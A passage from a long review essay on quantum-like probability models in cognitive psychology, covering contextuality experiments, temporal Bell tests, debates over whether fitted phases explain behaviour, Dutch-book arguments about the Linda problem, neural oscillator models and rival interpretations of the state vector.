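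|---|---|---|---|
| Gerda, Troll | beautiful, unattractive | Gerda 84, Troll 11 | 5 |
| Gerda, Troll | kind, evil | Gerda 80, Troll 15 | 5 |
| Snow Queen, Finn woman | beautiful, unattractive | Snow Queen 77, Finn woman 15 | 8 |
| Snow Queen, Finn woman | kind, evil | Snow Queen 54, Finn woman 32 | 14 |

S is about 3.35 and Δ about 1.07, which leaves an excess of 0.28. The 99.99% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.51. Without the mismatched answers, S is 4 and the excess is 0.45.

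The experiment fails two of Tull and Ozawa's conditions, because the share choosing "kind" was 82% with one pair of characters and 46% with the other, and S is above the quantum maximum. Cervantes and Dzhafarov compare only the excess, 0.45, with the quantum limit minus 2, which is 0.83. They acknowledge that this limit may not apply when no-signalling fails.

One objection is that the instructions built in the correlations, because anyone who follows them will match Gerda with "beautiful" and the Snow Queen with "evil", which guarantees that S is 4. Cervantes and Dzhafarov reply that the result could still have been non-contextual. When they changed each share by seven points, the table still contained only correct answers, but the excess was −0.004. When they chose the shares at random, about two thirds of the tables were not contextual.

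This shows that the result was not inevitable, but it doesn't make the correlations more interesting. If everyone answers correctly, the excess is 2 − Δ. Participants then affect the excess only through how much their preferences between the two correct answers vary with the context. The excess is larger when those preferences vary less.

Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018), in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, applied the same idea in six experiments with 6,192 people. In one, a fictional Alice orders two courses and wants exactly one to be high in calories. Participants chose for her in two of the three courses: soup or salad, burger or beans, and cake or coffee. The software rejected any answer that broke her rule. No fixed set of choices can follow the rule for every pair of courses. If the starter is high in calories, the main course must be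 low, so the dessert must be high, so the starter must be low. The results were contextual in five of the six experiments. In the sixth, about coloured figures, the direct influences were too large.

Basieva and colleagues also describe a simple classical model of these choices. In it, each person has a definite preference for all three courses. If her preferences for the two courses on offer satisfy Alice's rule, she reports them, and otherwise she picks one of the two allowed pairs at random. With the right mix of preferences, this model exactly fits all four experiments with three choices. Contextuality in Dzhafarov and Kujala's sense therefore does not exclude classical models, and they don't claim that it does.

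### Bell tests in time

Harald Atmanspacher and Thomas Filk proposed another kind of Bell test in 2010, which compares moments in time instead of two aspects. It concerns bistable perception, in which a drawing such as the Necker cube seems to flip between two orientations. Suppose that a viewer always sees one definite orientation and that reporting it changes nothing. If she sees different orientations at times 1 and 3, the drawing must have flipped between times 1 and 2 or between times 2 and 3. Therefore

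Pr(1 and 3 differ) ≤ Pr(1 and 2 differ) + Pr(2 and 3 differ).

Each viewer reports what she sees at only two of the three times. In a quantum-like model whose state vector turns by 30° from one time to the next, the two probabilities on the right are each 1/4 and the one on the left is 3/4, so the model violates the inequality.

A violation would count against models in which reporting changes nothing. It could not exclude classical models with disturbance, because the reports come in sequence and an earlier one can affect what the viewer sees later.

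Asano, Hashimoto and colleagues tested an inequality of this form in 2014 with Schröder's staircase, a drawing that can look like stairs seen from above or from below. They replaced times with angles of tilt. Three groups of about 50 people saw the drawing at eleven angles, in rising, falling or random order, and said which of two surfaces was in front. The researchers counted any violation as contextuality, even if it came from the order of the angles. When Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala subtracted direct influences from the results for 40°, 45° and 50°, they got −1.23.

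### Data with no single joint distribution

Even if quantum-like models can't exclude classical ones, they may be a convenient way to describe data from different contexts. *Hilbert Space Multidimensional Theory* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2018) aims to use them this way. Suppose people judge whether political candidates are attractive, honest, intelligent and unusual, but each person judges only one or two of these attributes. A standard statistical analysis assumes that all the results come from one joint distribution over the four attributes, which has 15 free probabilities.

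Busemeyer and Wang made up a set of results that no single joint distribution over four attributes can reproduce. In these results, 37% call a candidate honest when that is the only question, but 47% do after judging attractiveness. Order also matters for "intelligent" and "unusual". A quantum-like model can treat the attributes within each pair as incompatible and those in different pairs as compatible. It reproduces all the results with three fewer parameters than the joint distribution. Busemeyer and Wang also compared the theory with Bayesian networks on data from a large new experiment and concluded that the theory is viable.

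They caution that their test rules out only a joint distribution over the attributes people judged, and that a Bayesian could add hidden variables. Those variables could explain the results only if they made the answer to a question depend on its context. Otherwise the model would still imply a joint distribution over the judged attributes, which the test rules out.

Four of the made-up tables pair "attractive" or "honest" with "intelligent" or "unusual". Apart from rounding, each attribute gets the same share of yes answers whichever attribute it is paired with. Yet the Bell-CHSH sum is 2.25, so no joint distribution over the four attributes fits the tables. *The Quantum Rashomon Effect as a Failure of Gluing* (Ghose, 2025) compares this situation to local maps that agree wherever they overlap but can't be joined into one global map. It distinguishes this from direct influence, where the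 maps disagree on the overlaps.

If real people produced these four tables in a task with two separate aspects, the results would meet all of Tull and Ozawa's conditions. Researchers have begun to study how ordinary neurons could produce such results, but in 2026 Tull and Ozawa still described finding such results as a major challenge.

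## Whether a quantum-like model explains or only fits

No experiment has yet forced psychologists to give up classical models, so the case for quantum-like models depends on how well they explain behaviour. Some critics doubt that they explain it at all, including two researchers who use the models themselves, the linguist Reinhard Blutner and the physicist Peter beim Graben. In *Quantum mechanics meets cognitive science* (2010), they accept that the models have an advantage as descriptions, but argue that arbitrary parameters such as phases don't automatically make a model more explanatory and seem to make it less so.

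Spelled out, the charge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Quantum-like models contain quantities, such as angles and phases, that classical models lack.
2. Researchers choose the values of these quantities after seeing the data.
3. A quantity chosen to match some data does not explain those data.
4. Therefore the models only describe behaviour.

Tversky and Shafir's holiday experiment shows how strong the objection that a model only fits the data can be. They found that 54% of students would buy a holiday in Hawaii if they had passed an exam, 57% if they had failed, and 32% if they did not know the result. If the students think they have an even chance of passing, the two routes to buying have probabilities of 0.27 and 0.285, which add up to 0.555. A phase of about 115° gives an interference term of −0.235, which lowers the total to 0.32. But other phases would fit any other rate from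 11% to almost 100%. (The lower limit arises because the interference term for not buying has to be equal and opposite.) We therefore learn little from the fit about why the students hesitated.

### Whether the parameters are extra

Quantum-like models have parameters with no classical counterpart, but they do not always have more parameters in total, because incompatible questions can be represented in the same low-dimensional space.

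The usual alternatives add parameters too. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, replaces probabilities with decision weights that exaggerate small probabilities. This accounts for the Allais paradox but not for Ellsberg's box, where people don't know the probabilities, so in 1995 Tversky and Fox attached weights directly to events. One set of weights that works is 1/3 for red, 0 for green, 2/3 for "green or blue" and 1/3 for "red or blue".

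These weights can't account for the Linda problem, because an event never gets more weight than a broader event that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that in this case people judge probability by resemblance to a typical case. Blutner and beim Graben find these separate explanations eclectic, and they think one formalism for all the puzzles would be better, even if it has free parameters.

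### Whether researchers choose them too late

Researchers could fix some of the parameters in advance by measuring them in a separate task. Psychologists have long represented concepts as points in a space, with similar concepts close together, and can estimate the distances from people's similarity ratings. Blutner and beim Graben think combining these geometric models with quantum theory could bring real progress. The angle between "feminist" and "bank teller" would then depend on how people see the two groups, and researchers could not adjust it to fit the ratings of Linda.

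Suppose one group of participants gives "Linda is a feminist" a probability of 0.9. A second group, who have never heard of Linda, give a typical feminist a probability of 0.2 of being a bank teller. In the two-dimensional model, "feminist, then bank teller" has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The route through "not feminist" has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, because the two conditional probabilities of "bank teller" must add up to 1. With real amplitudes, "bank teller" alone has probability 0.02 if the two routes cancel and 0.50 if they reinforce each other. The model predicts the conjunction fallacy only in the first case. With complex amplitudes, any probability between 0.02 and 0.50 is possible. Measuring similarity would therefore fix the angle but not the phase, which determines where in that range the probability falls.

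Researchers also have to decide whether two questions are incompatible. Pothos, Waddup and colleagues (2021), in *What Is Rational and Irrational in Human Decision Making*, concede that the assumption of incompatibility "can be hard to justify independently". Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues (2017), in *The rational status of quantum cognition*, suggest three signs of incompatibility: the answers depend on the order of the questions, making one judgement changes later ones, and people consider the questions one after the other rather than together. The third sign would be especially useful, because a researcher could look for it without using the probabilities the model has to explain. Pothos and colleagues describe such tests as future work.

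The second premise therefore holds for most phases and many decisions about incompatibility, but not for predictions with no adjustable quantity, such as the QQ equality.

### What a fitted number can explain

The third premise is too strong. Newton's theory doesn't determine the strength of gravity, so physicists must measure it. But the value they obtain from lead weights in a laboratory also works for the planets, and nobody thinks that measuring it makes the theory a mere description. A fitted number can help explain new data if researchers use the same value for them.

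Few parameter values in quantum-like models have been shown to predict behavior in a task other than the one they were fitted to. Pothos and Busemeyer used one pair of values for the Prisoner's Dilemma and a different pair for the two-stage gamble. If the values from the Prisoner's Dilemma had also predicted people's choices in the gamble, the model would have explained much more.

Defenders of quantum-like models apply a similar standard to classical models. A classical model can fit any order effect if the researcher assumes that the first question puts people in a new frame of mind. In their 2021 paper, Pothos and colleagues call such a model "devoid of explanatory value", because nothing determines the frame of mind in advance. By the same standard, a quantum-like model explains little if the researcher chooses a new phase for every pair of questions.

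Many individual fits therefore only describe the data, but this is not true of quantum-like models in general. Blutner and beim Graben later took a similar view, writing that the models can sometimes explain and giving the QQ equality as their best example. They also believed that only quantum theory could account for the equality, which the later classical models have shown to be wrong. They added that the field has few experiments, compared with physics, that directly demonstrate a need for quantum theory.

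### Quantum theory as Newspeak

Michael Lee and Wolf Vanpaemel made a different objection in a 2013 commentary on Pothos and Busemeyer's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They compared quantum-like models to Newspeak, the language of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which leaves its speakers without words for certain thoughts. They complained that the formalism builds indefiniteness into the mind, whereas a better model would remove it. They also reversed a contrast that the psychologist Steven Sloman had drawn in praising Busemeyer and Bruza (2012), between quantum theory and mathematical models that seem like "mere formal exercises".

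Bell tests give physicists a reason to accept some indefiniteness, but psychologists have no comparable result. If two people with the same state vector give different answers, a psychologist can still ask whether they remembered different things or understood the question differently. A psychologist who uses superposition can ask this too, but one who regards the state vector as a complete description has no reason to.

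The classical models of question order support the objection, since they fit the same polls without assuming that opinions are indefinite. But researchers built these models in response to the QQ equality, so the new vocabulary evidently did not stop them from thinking of alternatives.

### Marr's three levels

Danielle Navarro and Ian Fuss, in another of the 2013 commentaries, discuss what kind of theory a quantum-like model is. They use three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982. He illustrated them with a cash register:

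- At the computational level, a theory specifies what problem a system solves and why its solution is the right one. A cash register adds up prices, because the total should not depend on the order of the items.
- At the algorithmic level, a theory describes how the system represents the problem and what steps it takes, such as adding the last digits first and carrying the one.
- At the level of implementation, it describes the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as cogs or microchips.

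Quantum-like models don't describe how the brain implements them, since they assume an ordinary brain. Navarro and Fuss think the models make most sense at the algorithmic level, and ask for clear interpretations of basic mechanisms such as interference. In a third commentary, Bradley Love warns that a theory stated only at the computational level has too few constraints. He suggests grounding quantum-like models in psychological mechanisms, so that researchers could test them with data on mental processes.

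The level of explanation affects what counts as evidence. If people who judge "feminist and bank teller" really project their state onto "feminist" first, that step should take time. If the theory is computational, response times matter less, but its defenders have to say what problem quantum probability solves and why it is a good solution.

In 2021 Pothos and colleagues wrote that psychologists did not know why quantum theory should suit the mind. They suggested that people might use separate heuristics whose results sometimes resemble those of quantum theory. Two lines of work try to give a better reason, one based on limited perspectives and the other on rational betting.

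### A firefly behind two windows

Blutner and beim Graben try to derive the formalism from limited views of an ordinary system. Their main example, from the mathematician David Foulis, is a firefly that moves around in a box and glows from time to time. A frosted window at the front shows only whether the light is on the left or the right, and a similar window at the side shows only whether it is toward the front or the back. An observer can look through only one window at a time.

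One window can show left, right or dark, and the other can show near, far or dark. Each set of results obeys classical logic, but the two sets together break the distributive law. An example is the statement "The firefly is on the left, or it is neither on the left nor far away." Only seeing darkness guarantees "neither on the left nor far away", because neither window can single out the near right-hand quarter of the box. So, as far as an observer can establish, the statement amounts to "left or dark".

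The distributive law would turn the statement into "(left or not left) and (left or not far)". The first half is always true. No observation can show that the second half is false, because that would require singling out the far right-hand quarter, which neither window can do. The law would therefore make the whole statement certain. But the statement amounts to "left or dark", which is false whenever the firefly glows on the right.

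Under some further technical conditions, logical structures of this kind are equivalent to the subspaces of a Hilbert space. Gleason's theorem then gives the Born rule. For the firefly, Blutner and beim Graben use a three-dimensional space in which both windows share the axis for "dark", and the axes for "left" and "right" are at an angle to those for "near" and "far". They suggest people are in a similar position, because limited mental resources prevent them from taking every perspective at once.

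Timing can affect whether two perspectives are compatible. Suppose the firefly flies in a circle at constant speed. If it flashes twice per lap, someone at the front window may see right, left, right, left, and never find out whether it is near or far. If it flashes four times per lap, they can work this out from the sequence of flashes, and the two perspectives become compatible.

The firefly example gives a plausible reason why a person might treat questions as incompatible, but it does not imply quantum probabilities. If the firefly stays in the near left-hand quarter and keeps glowing, the front window is certain to show "left" and the side window "near". No state vector can make both results certain if their axes are at an angle to each other. Gleason's theorem does not exclude this case, because it applies only when every subspace has a probability, and the two windows test only a few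 subspaces.

Blutner and beim Graben calculate the angle from the firefly's probabilities. This gives the angle a meaning but also makes it one more quantity that depends on the data. They acknowledge that a third window in the roof would remove the incompatibility, since the firefly is always in a definite place.

### Bets that always lose

Bayesians often defend classical probability by pointing out that people who violate its rules can lose money whatever happens, through a set of bets called a Dutch book.

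In Morier and Borgida's study, the average ratings gave "feminist and bank teller" a probability of 0.36 and "bank teller" a probability of 0.26. A bettor with these probabilities should be willing to pay $36 for a ticket that pays $100 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and to sell for $26 a ticket that pays $100 if Linda is a bank teller. The two trades cost the bettor $10. That is the whole loss if Linda is not a bank teller, because neither ticket pays, or if she is a feminist bank teller, because the two payments cancel out. If Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, the bettor also has to pay $100 on the ticket they sold, and loses $110 in total.

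Pothos and colleagues (2017) show how someone who uses quantum probabilities can avoid this. They treat "bank teller" on its own and "bank teller" in the context of feminism as different propositions. The first can then be false while the conjunction containing the second is true, in which case the same bettor wins $90. If all the bets concern one set of questions in one order, quantum probabilities obey the classical rules, so nobody can make a Dutch book against the bettor.

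Sometimes the same words do describe two different events. In one of their examples, the parents of a baby called Eve bet on her sleeping position. She sleeps on her front with probability 0.9 and stays where she is unless someone wakes her by checking on her. Suppose a check makes her roll over half the time. The probability that her parents find her on her front at ten and on her back at eleven is then 0.45. If nobody checks at ten, the probability that she is on her back at eleven is only 0.1. A parent who bets according to these numbers is not committing a fallacy.

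Linda's case is different, because a single employment record would settle both bets about whether she is a bank teller. Pothos and colleagues agree that the usual judgements about her and about the Scandinavian with blond hair and blue eyes are mistakes. On their account, people mistakenly treat the questions as if their meaning depended on context, then reason correctly from there.

Pothos and colleagues tested this idea with 1,838 people, recruited online and divided among six conditions. Some participants estimated how many out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, with no other question on the screen. Others saw that question on the same screen as questions about feminists and feminist bank tellers. The typical estimate was about 9 when the question appeared alone and 11 when it appeared with the others (p = 0.043). A question about whether an unimaginative man called Bill plays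 jazz produced a similar difference. But people may raise an estimate slightly when they see other questions beside it, even if the question's meaning stays the same. They call the result only suggestive.

This experiment's design also raises a problem for their defence of the fallacy. They assume that "bank teller" takes on its feminist meaning when it appears on the same screen as the question about feminism. But in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, participants ranked "bank teller" and the conjunction in the same list. On their assumption, "bank teller" has one meaning throughout that list, so anyone who ranks the conjunction higher is again open to a Dutch book.

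Even where the defence works, it doesn't show that a mind should reason with quantum probabilities. Avoiding a guaranteed loss is a very weak requirement. Someone who is 99% sure that Linda is an astronaut can meet it by giving a 1% probability to her not being one. Pothos and colleagues point out that a classical reasoner who treats the two propositions as separate events avoids the same losses. They still prefer quantum theory because it restricts how the two probabilities can be related, whereas a classical modeller has to decide this case by case. That may make quantum theory a better explanation of what people do, but it doesn't make people who reason with it more rational.

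### How the models score

In 2021, Pothos and colleagues defended the quantum-like account of the Linda problem mainly by pointing to its breadth. The same principles cover the conjunction fallacy, errors about "or" statements and, with small changes, order effects and belief updating. Huang and colleagues extend the list to other areas, such as how people combine concepts. But researchers can use the same formalism in two areas without giving the same explanation in both.

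La Mura's account of the Allais and Ellsberg puzzles is a good test of unification, because he uses one formula for both. The formula includes an entry for the combination of winning and getting nothing. If this entry is the same for both prizes in the Allais problem, as in his example, it must be negative to reproduce people's choices, whatever the utilities of the prizes, while in Ellsberg's problem it must be positive. Modeling someone who shows both patterns therefore requires entries with opposite signs, and the theory doesn't explain why they would differ.

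The size of the effect in Ellsberg's problem also depends on how the modeller represents ignorance. If the box contains either 200 green balls or none, the advantage of betting on red is 0.47 times the entry. If every number from 0 to 200 is equally likely, it is 0.11 times the entry. So the models unify the effects only moderately, because they describe many effects with one kind of mathematics, but the numbers for one effect seldom help to predict another.

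Quantum-like models do best on risky prediction because of the QQ equality, which surveys with large order effects could easily have contradicted. Classical models can also imply the equality, but this does not cancel the success, because researchers proposed those models after the surveys had confirmed it. Reciprocity was an equally risky prediction, but it failed in the surveys, and the models with larger subspaces do not predict it.

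A good explanation should also help us change behaviour. The quantum-like account predicts that the conjunction fallacy should become rarer when people learn to treat the two questions as compatible. The 2017 paper by Pothos and colleagues lists several studies that fit this prediction. Agnoli and Krantz reduced the fallacy in 1989 with brief training in the algebra of sets, and Nilsson and colleagues found fewer errors when people were more familiar with the material. These results support the account only weakly, since almost any theory predicts that people who have studied sets will make fewer mistakes about them.

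The quantum-like model makes a more specific prediction. If training makes the questions compatible, it should remove order effects as well as the fallacy. To test this, an experimenter could train half the participants and then ask everyone the questions about Linda in one order or the other. If the training reduced the fallacy but not the order effects, compatibility would not explain the improvement.

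The models are weakest on mechanism. In the holiday example, a phase of 115° makes the two routes to buying partly cancel, but the model does not specify what in a student's thinking has that phase. Tversky and Shafir's explanation is more concrete. A student who has passed wants a reward, and one who has failed wants consolation, but one who does not know the result has no clear reason to go. If this explanation is right, the effect should shrink in an experiment where students have a reason for the trip that does not depend on the exam, such as a friend's wedding in Hawaii.

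Defenders of the interference account would have to find something that changes the phase, and then predict how many more students would buy the holiday as a result. The Quantum Sequential Sampler describes a mental process for turning a probability into a rating, but it gives no mechanism for interference.

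## What the state vector commits a theory of mind to

Someone who accepts a quantum-like model, even as a partial explanation, still has to decide what it implies about people's minds. Some researchers draw a bold conclusion. *On the Existence of Quantum Wave Function and Quantum Interference Effects* (2008) calls wave functions, the physicist's name for state vectors, "mental entities", and contrasts this with the usual view that attitudes are well defined before anyone elicits them. The reasoning seems to run as follows:

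1. Quantum-like models predict people's answers well.
2. If a model predicts well, we have reason to believe in what it posits.
3. The models posit that a person in a superposition has no definite belief about a question until she answers it.
4. So we have reason to think that she had no definite belief.

Philosophers who infer a model's truth from its success usually limit the inference to the assumptions its predictions need. Models with projective measurement need indefiniteness. If every respondent's vector lay on both an answer about Clinton and an answer about Gore, projection would never move it, and question order would make no difference. But other models can make the same predictions without indefiniteness. Ozawa and Khrennikov's model allows order effects and implies the QQ equality, although everyone in it has definite opinions. When models with and without indefiniteness predict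 equally well, their success can't show whether people had definite opinions.

The argument also assumes that the vector leaves nothing out. A life table can give the correct chance that a 60-year-old man will die within a year without showing which men have heart disease. A vector could likewise give the right probabilities but omit a belief the person already has.

Researchers also disagree about what the vector stands for, and this affects how far the argument gets.

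### A device for predicting answers

Plotnitsky (2022), in *Most tantumising state of affairs*, holds that a theory can predict well without describing what lies behind its predictions. He follows Bohr's view of quantum physics and gives the example of a photon whose polarisation may be measured as horizontal or vertical. Before the measurement, the photon's state vector is a weighted sum of the vectors for the two results. On Plotnitsky's view, only the vectors are in a superposition, though many people would say that the photon itself is in two states at once. He holds that we can say nothing about the photon between observations.

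On this view, a psychologist can use the vector to calculate how likely the woman with the job is to say "secure", but the vector need not describe anything in her mind. Plotnitsky accepts that she has thoughts, but holds that it may be impossible to represent thinking mathematically. By his own account, most people who use quantum-like models disagree with him. In *On "Decisions and Revisions Which a Minute Will Reverse"* (2021), he discusses two approaches that use the formalism to represent thinking, one by Khrennikov and one by D'Ariano and Faggin.

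Taking this position means giving up explanation. If the vector describes nothing, projecting it onto "feminist" can't explain why people overrate the chance that Linda is a feminist bank teller, and there would be little reason to expect an angle that fits one task to work in another. The caution is also harder to justify in psychology than in physics. Plotnitsky treats the brain as a black box, but researchers can look inside it by recording from neurons.

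### Dispositions to answer

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that beliefs are dispositions, like the solubility of a sugar lump, which is soluble before anyone drops it in tea. On his view, believing that the ice is thin consists in having tendencies such as to say so, to skate warily and to imagine accidents. A state vector fits this view well, because it gives the probability of each answer to every question in the model. *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* (Tsuchiya, Bruza and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes states as functions that return the expected result of a measurement, although it applies the idea mainly to experience.

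On this reading, a person in a superposition has definite tendencies, and nothing is missing. The woman whose vector lies at 45° will say "secure" half the time and "ready" every time. She has no answer yet, but we wouldn't expect one before she hears the question. It is also unsurprising that answering changes her tendencies, just as a match stops being flammable once someone strikes it.

The dispositional reading makes the state vector easy to accept because the vector only has to represent tendencies to answer. Tull and Ozawa's three-state classical model also represents these tendencies, so the reading gives no reason to prefer a Hilbert space. It also leaves the tendencies unexplained. Sugar dissolves because water pulls its molecules apart, and a psychologist would want to know what in the woman produces her tendencies to answer. For Ryle, beliefs also show in much more than answers.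 If she says that her job is secure but stops spending money, a vector fitted only to her answers will leave out what her spending shows about her belief.

### States of a concept

Aerts and colleagues are realists about the state, but they attribute it to a "conceptual entity", the situation that a questionnaire puts in front of each participant, rather than to the participant. They call their approach "operational-realistic". It is operational because they tie every element of the formalism to something an experimenter does, and realistic because they take the state to be an aspect of the entity under study.

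Their standard example is the concept of fruit. Adding the word "juicy" changes its state to "juicy fruits". When a participant asked to pick a typical fruit chooses an apple, the state changes to "the fruit is an apple". In the Gallup poll, the concept is honesty and trustworthiness, and a yes about Gore changes its state to "Gore is honest". Before the participant answers, the concept is indefinite, since "fruit" means no fruit in particular. This doesn't imply that the participant had no favourite fruit. The argument from success therefore supports a conclusion about the concept but not about the person.

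Aerts and colleagues admit that conceptual entities are "much less real than physical entities". Their realism also requires the experimenter to present every participant with the same state, which they concede is sometimes hard to control. The word "fruit" may suggest mangoes to one participant and apples to another. If the initial state varies with the participant, it begins to look like the participant's state of mind again.

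### A pattern in an ordinary brain

The state vector might describe a real large-scale pattern in a brain made of ordinary neurons, just as temperature is real although no single molecule has one. In *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, Emori, Khrennikov and Iriki (2026) conjecture that the brain's networks are organised to generate quantum-like states. They call their use of quantum vocabulary "mathematical, not ontological", but their conjecture is about what brains do, so it needs a mechanism. *Simplicity behind Absurdity*, the Ernst Strüngmann Forum's programme for a September 2025 meeting in Frankfurt, lists the link between oscillating brain networks and quantum-like models among the open questions.

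One detailed proposal is *Quantum-like model of behavioral response computation using neural oscillators* (de Barros, 2012), which takes a learning model that de Barros developed with Patrick Suppes and Gary Oas and applies it to Tversky and Shafir's two-stage gamble.

The basic unit is a group of perhaps thousands of neurons that fire at the same rate. De Barros treats each group as a single oscillator and describes it by its phase, or how far it is through its cycle. One oscillator represents having won the first round and another represents having lost it. Two more represent the responses, gambling again and stopping.

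When a player learns that she has won, the "won" oscillator becomes active and activates both response oscillators. Each oscillator then speeds up or slows down depending on the phases of the others. The phase φᵢ of oscillator i changes at the rate

ωᵢ − Σⱼ [Eᵢⱼ sin(φᵢ − φⱼ) + Iᵢⱼ cos(φᵢ − φⱼ)],

where ωᵢ is its natural rate, and E and I are the strengths of the excitatory and inhibitory connections. Excitatory connections pull two oscillators into step, and inhibitory connections keep them apart. After training, the gambling oscillator settles at some phase δ from the "won" oscillator, and the stopping oscillator settles half a cycle further on.

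Groups that fire in step reinforce each other. To find the strength of a response, de Barros adds its oscillation to that of the stimulus, squares the sum and averages it over time. If both oscillations have height A, the strengths are

A²(1 + cos δ) for gambling and A²(1 − cos δ) for stopping.

Their difference divided by their sum is cos δ, and the player gambles if this is positive. The oscillators start at random phases, so cos δ varies from trial to trial. Its standard deviation was 0.05 in one simulation. With that much variation, a player trained toward a cos δ of 0.025 would gamble 69% of the time.

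If the player doesn't know the result, both stimulus oscillators become active. Since winning excludes losing, they inhibit each other. Each response now combines three oscillations. If the gambling oscillator is at phase α from "won" and phase β from "lost", its strength is

A²(3/2 + cos α + cos β + cos(α − β)).

The last term depends only on the phase between "won" and "lost", so it is the same for stopping as for gambling and can't favour either response. The choice changes because four connected oscillators settle at different phases from three, and the new gambling rate need not lie between the other two.

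The simulation produced gambling rates of 58% after a win, 63% after a loss and 36% when both stimulus oscillators were active. Tversky and Shafir's rates were 69%, 59% and 36%. The model reproduces the disjunction effect, but its rate is higher after a loss than after a win, the reverse of Tversky and Shafir's result. Swapping the two labels would fix this. The agreement is a weak test of the model because de Barros set the connection strengths directly instead of using learned values.

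A better test of the oscillator model would use a drug that suppresses inhibitory synapses. In the model, interference depends on inhibition between the two stimulus oscillators, so the drug should weaken the interference. This inhibition is a physical cause that an experimenter could change, whereas a fitted phase provides no such cause. The experiment would be hard to do safely in people, because drugs that block inhibition throughout the brain can cause seizures.

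In this model, the player has no stored answer before the question, only connections that will produce one, yet every oscillator has a definite phase at every moment. Similarly, a pocket calculator contains no answer to 17 × 23 until someone enters the problem, but nothing inside it is indefinite. One can therefore accept that people often have no belief until asked without concluding that their brains are in an unusual state.

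### When the vector and the neurons disagree

A mechanism of this kind can also produce behaviour that the vector describes badly. In *Beyond the quantum formalism*, de Barros (2013) considers oscillators that answer three yes-no questions, X, Y and Z, two at a time. Scoring yes as +1 and no as −1, he supposes average products of −2/3 for X and Y, −1/2 for X and Z, and 0 for Y and Z. No joint distribution over three definite answers can give these averages. For any three answers, the products add up to 3 or −1, so their averages must add up to at least −1. Here they add up to −7/6.

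If the three questions are compatible, a quantum-like model also implies a joint distribution, so it can't produce these averages either. The modeller can make it reproduce them by adding axes that record which pair of questions is active. But the enlarged model makes no prediction for all three stimuli active together, so the average product of the three answers could be anything from −1 to 1. The oscillator model limits that average to a narrower range, and a psychologist who understood the oscillators would learn nothing more from the vector.

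In *Coupling quantum-like cognition with the neuronal networks within generalized probability theory*, Khrennikov, Ozawa and colleagues (2024) describe a neuronal network without using a Hilbert space. They represent it by a matrix whose entries are based on the probability that one neuron signals another within a given time. Each such matrix can be written as a mixture of elementary matrices in exactly one way, so the state is classical and contains no superposition. Order and disjunction effects still occur because a measurement can change the matrix. They say that the neural mechanism behind quantum-like behaviour remains unknown and that their model is far from experimental use.

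Saha and Scholes (2025), in *Multi-Dimensional Quantum-like Resources from Complex Synchronized Networks*, keep the state vectors but build them from classical parts. In the simplest case, they take two networks in which every node has k links and connect each node to l nodes in the other network. Two patterns stand out mathematically from the rest, one in which the networks move together and one in which they move in opposition. Combinations of these patterns form a two-dimensional space, like the one for a yes-no question. The nodes could be neurons, people in a social network or oscillators in a circuit. Since so many systems contain such a space, finding one in the brain would not show that people's answers follow the Born rule.

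The same problem affects the proposal by Emori and colleagues that the covariance matrix of neural oscillations, which records how each pair of oscillations varies together, plays the role of a density matrix. Any covariance matrix, even one for people's heights and weights, meets the mathematical definition of a density matrix once we divide it by its trace. The interesting claim would be that the Born rule, applied to the brain's covariance matrix, predicts what a person will say.

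Emori and colleagues also want to test recordings of brain activity against a Bell inequality for three moments in time, and call this criterion definitive. But if each recording includes a value of +1 or −1 for all three moments, arithmetic guarantees that the averages satisfy the inequality, whatever the brain is doing. A violation could appear only if different pairs of moments came from different trials, and those trials might differ in other ways too.

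### Quantum physics in the brain

The political scientist Alexander Wendt takes the physics literally and describes human beings as "walking wave functions". Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff locate quantum processes in microtubules, hollow protein tubes inside neurons. If an undecided voter's brain were in a physical superposition of two opinions, the conclusion of the argument from success would be true in the strongest sense.

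The main objection is decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings turns a superposition into a mixture. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated that superpositions in neurons and microtubules would typically last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. The processes they are supposed to influence take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds, at least ten billion times as long. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) also concludes that any superposition would disappear far too soon to matter for thought.

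Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that corrected estimates make the lifetimes comparable to the timescales of the relevant processes. According to *Quantum Models of Mind*, they accepted Tegmark's result for neurons and disputed it only for microtubules, partly because he had modelled a different kind of superposition. That is a large concession, because an opinion about Clinton presumably involves many neurons, so a superposition confined to microtubules would not by itself make the opinion indefinite.

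Quantum-like models do not assume quantum physics in the brain, so decoherence there does not count against them, and their success is not evidence for a quantum brain. Some of them also fit the judgements of GPT-5, which runs on ordinary computers. Bell tests are unlikely to provide evidence for a quantum brain either. Light crosses a brain in less than a billionth of a second, so, as de Barros argues, an ordinary signal could always connect two parts of it long before a person makes a judgement.

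### Minds without stored representations

In *The Phenomenological Mind*, Hoyte, Bruza and Thompson draw a different conclusion from indefiniteness. They contrast the "computational mind", which works with inner representations, with a "phenomenological mind", which does not depend on any pre-existing mental representation of an objective world. They call this view cognitively anti-realist and think that quantum-like models offer a rigorous way to explore it.

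This is a much stronger claim than that people lack answers. A respondent may have no view on whether Gore is honest and still remember his face, his job and his speeches. In the oscillator model, groups of neurons represent winning and losing, even though the brain works out a response only when it needs one. Order effects might show that an answer did not exist beforehand, but they can't show that the memories or representations used to form it were also missing.

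The table compares what the positions imply about someone who has not yet heard a question:

| What the vector is | Does she already have a belief? | Does introspection report it or make it? | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictive device | The model doesn't say | The model doesn't say | Only failed predictions |
| A summary of dispositions | Yes, as a set of tendencies that may conflict | It triggers a tendency and may change it | Two people with all the same tendencies but different beliefs |
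| A state of a concept | The model describes the concept, not her | It changes the state of the concept | Answers that no shared initial state can account for |
| A pattern in an ordinary brain | Often she has only the means to produce one | It often makes it | Brain activity that never changes as the vector does |
| Quantum physics in the brain | Not if she is in a superposition | It makes it | Superpositions that vanish too fast to affect thought |
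| A tool for anti-realists | No | It makes it | Brain recordings that reveal her answer in advance |

### Beliefs and desires as reasons

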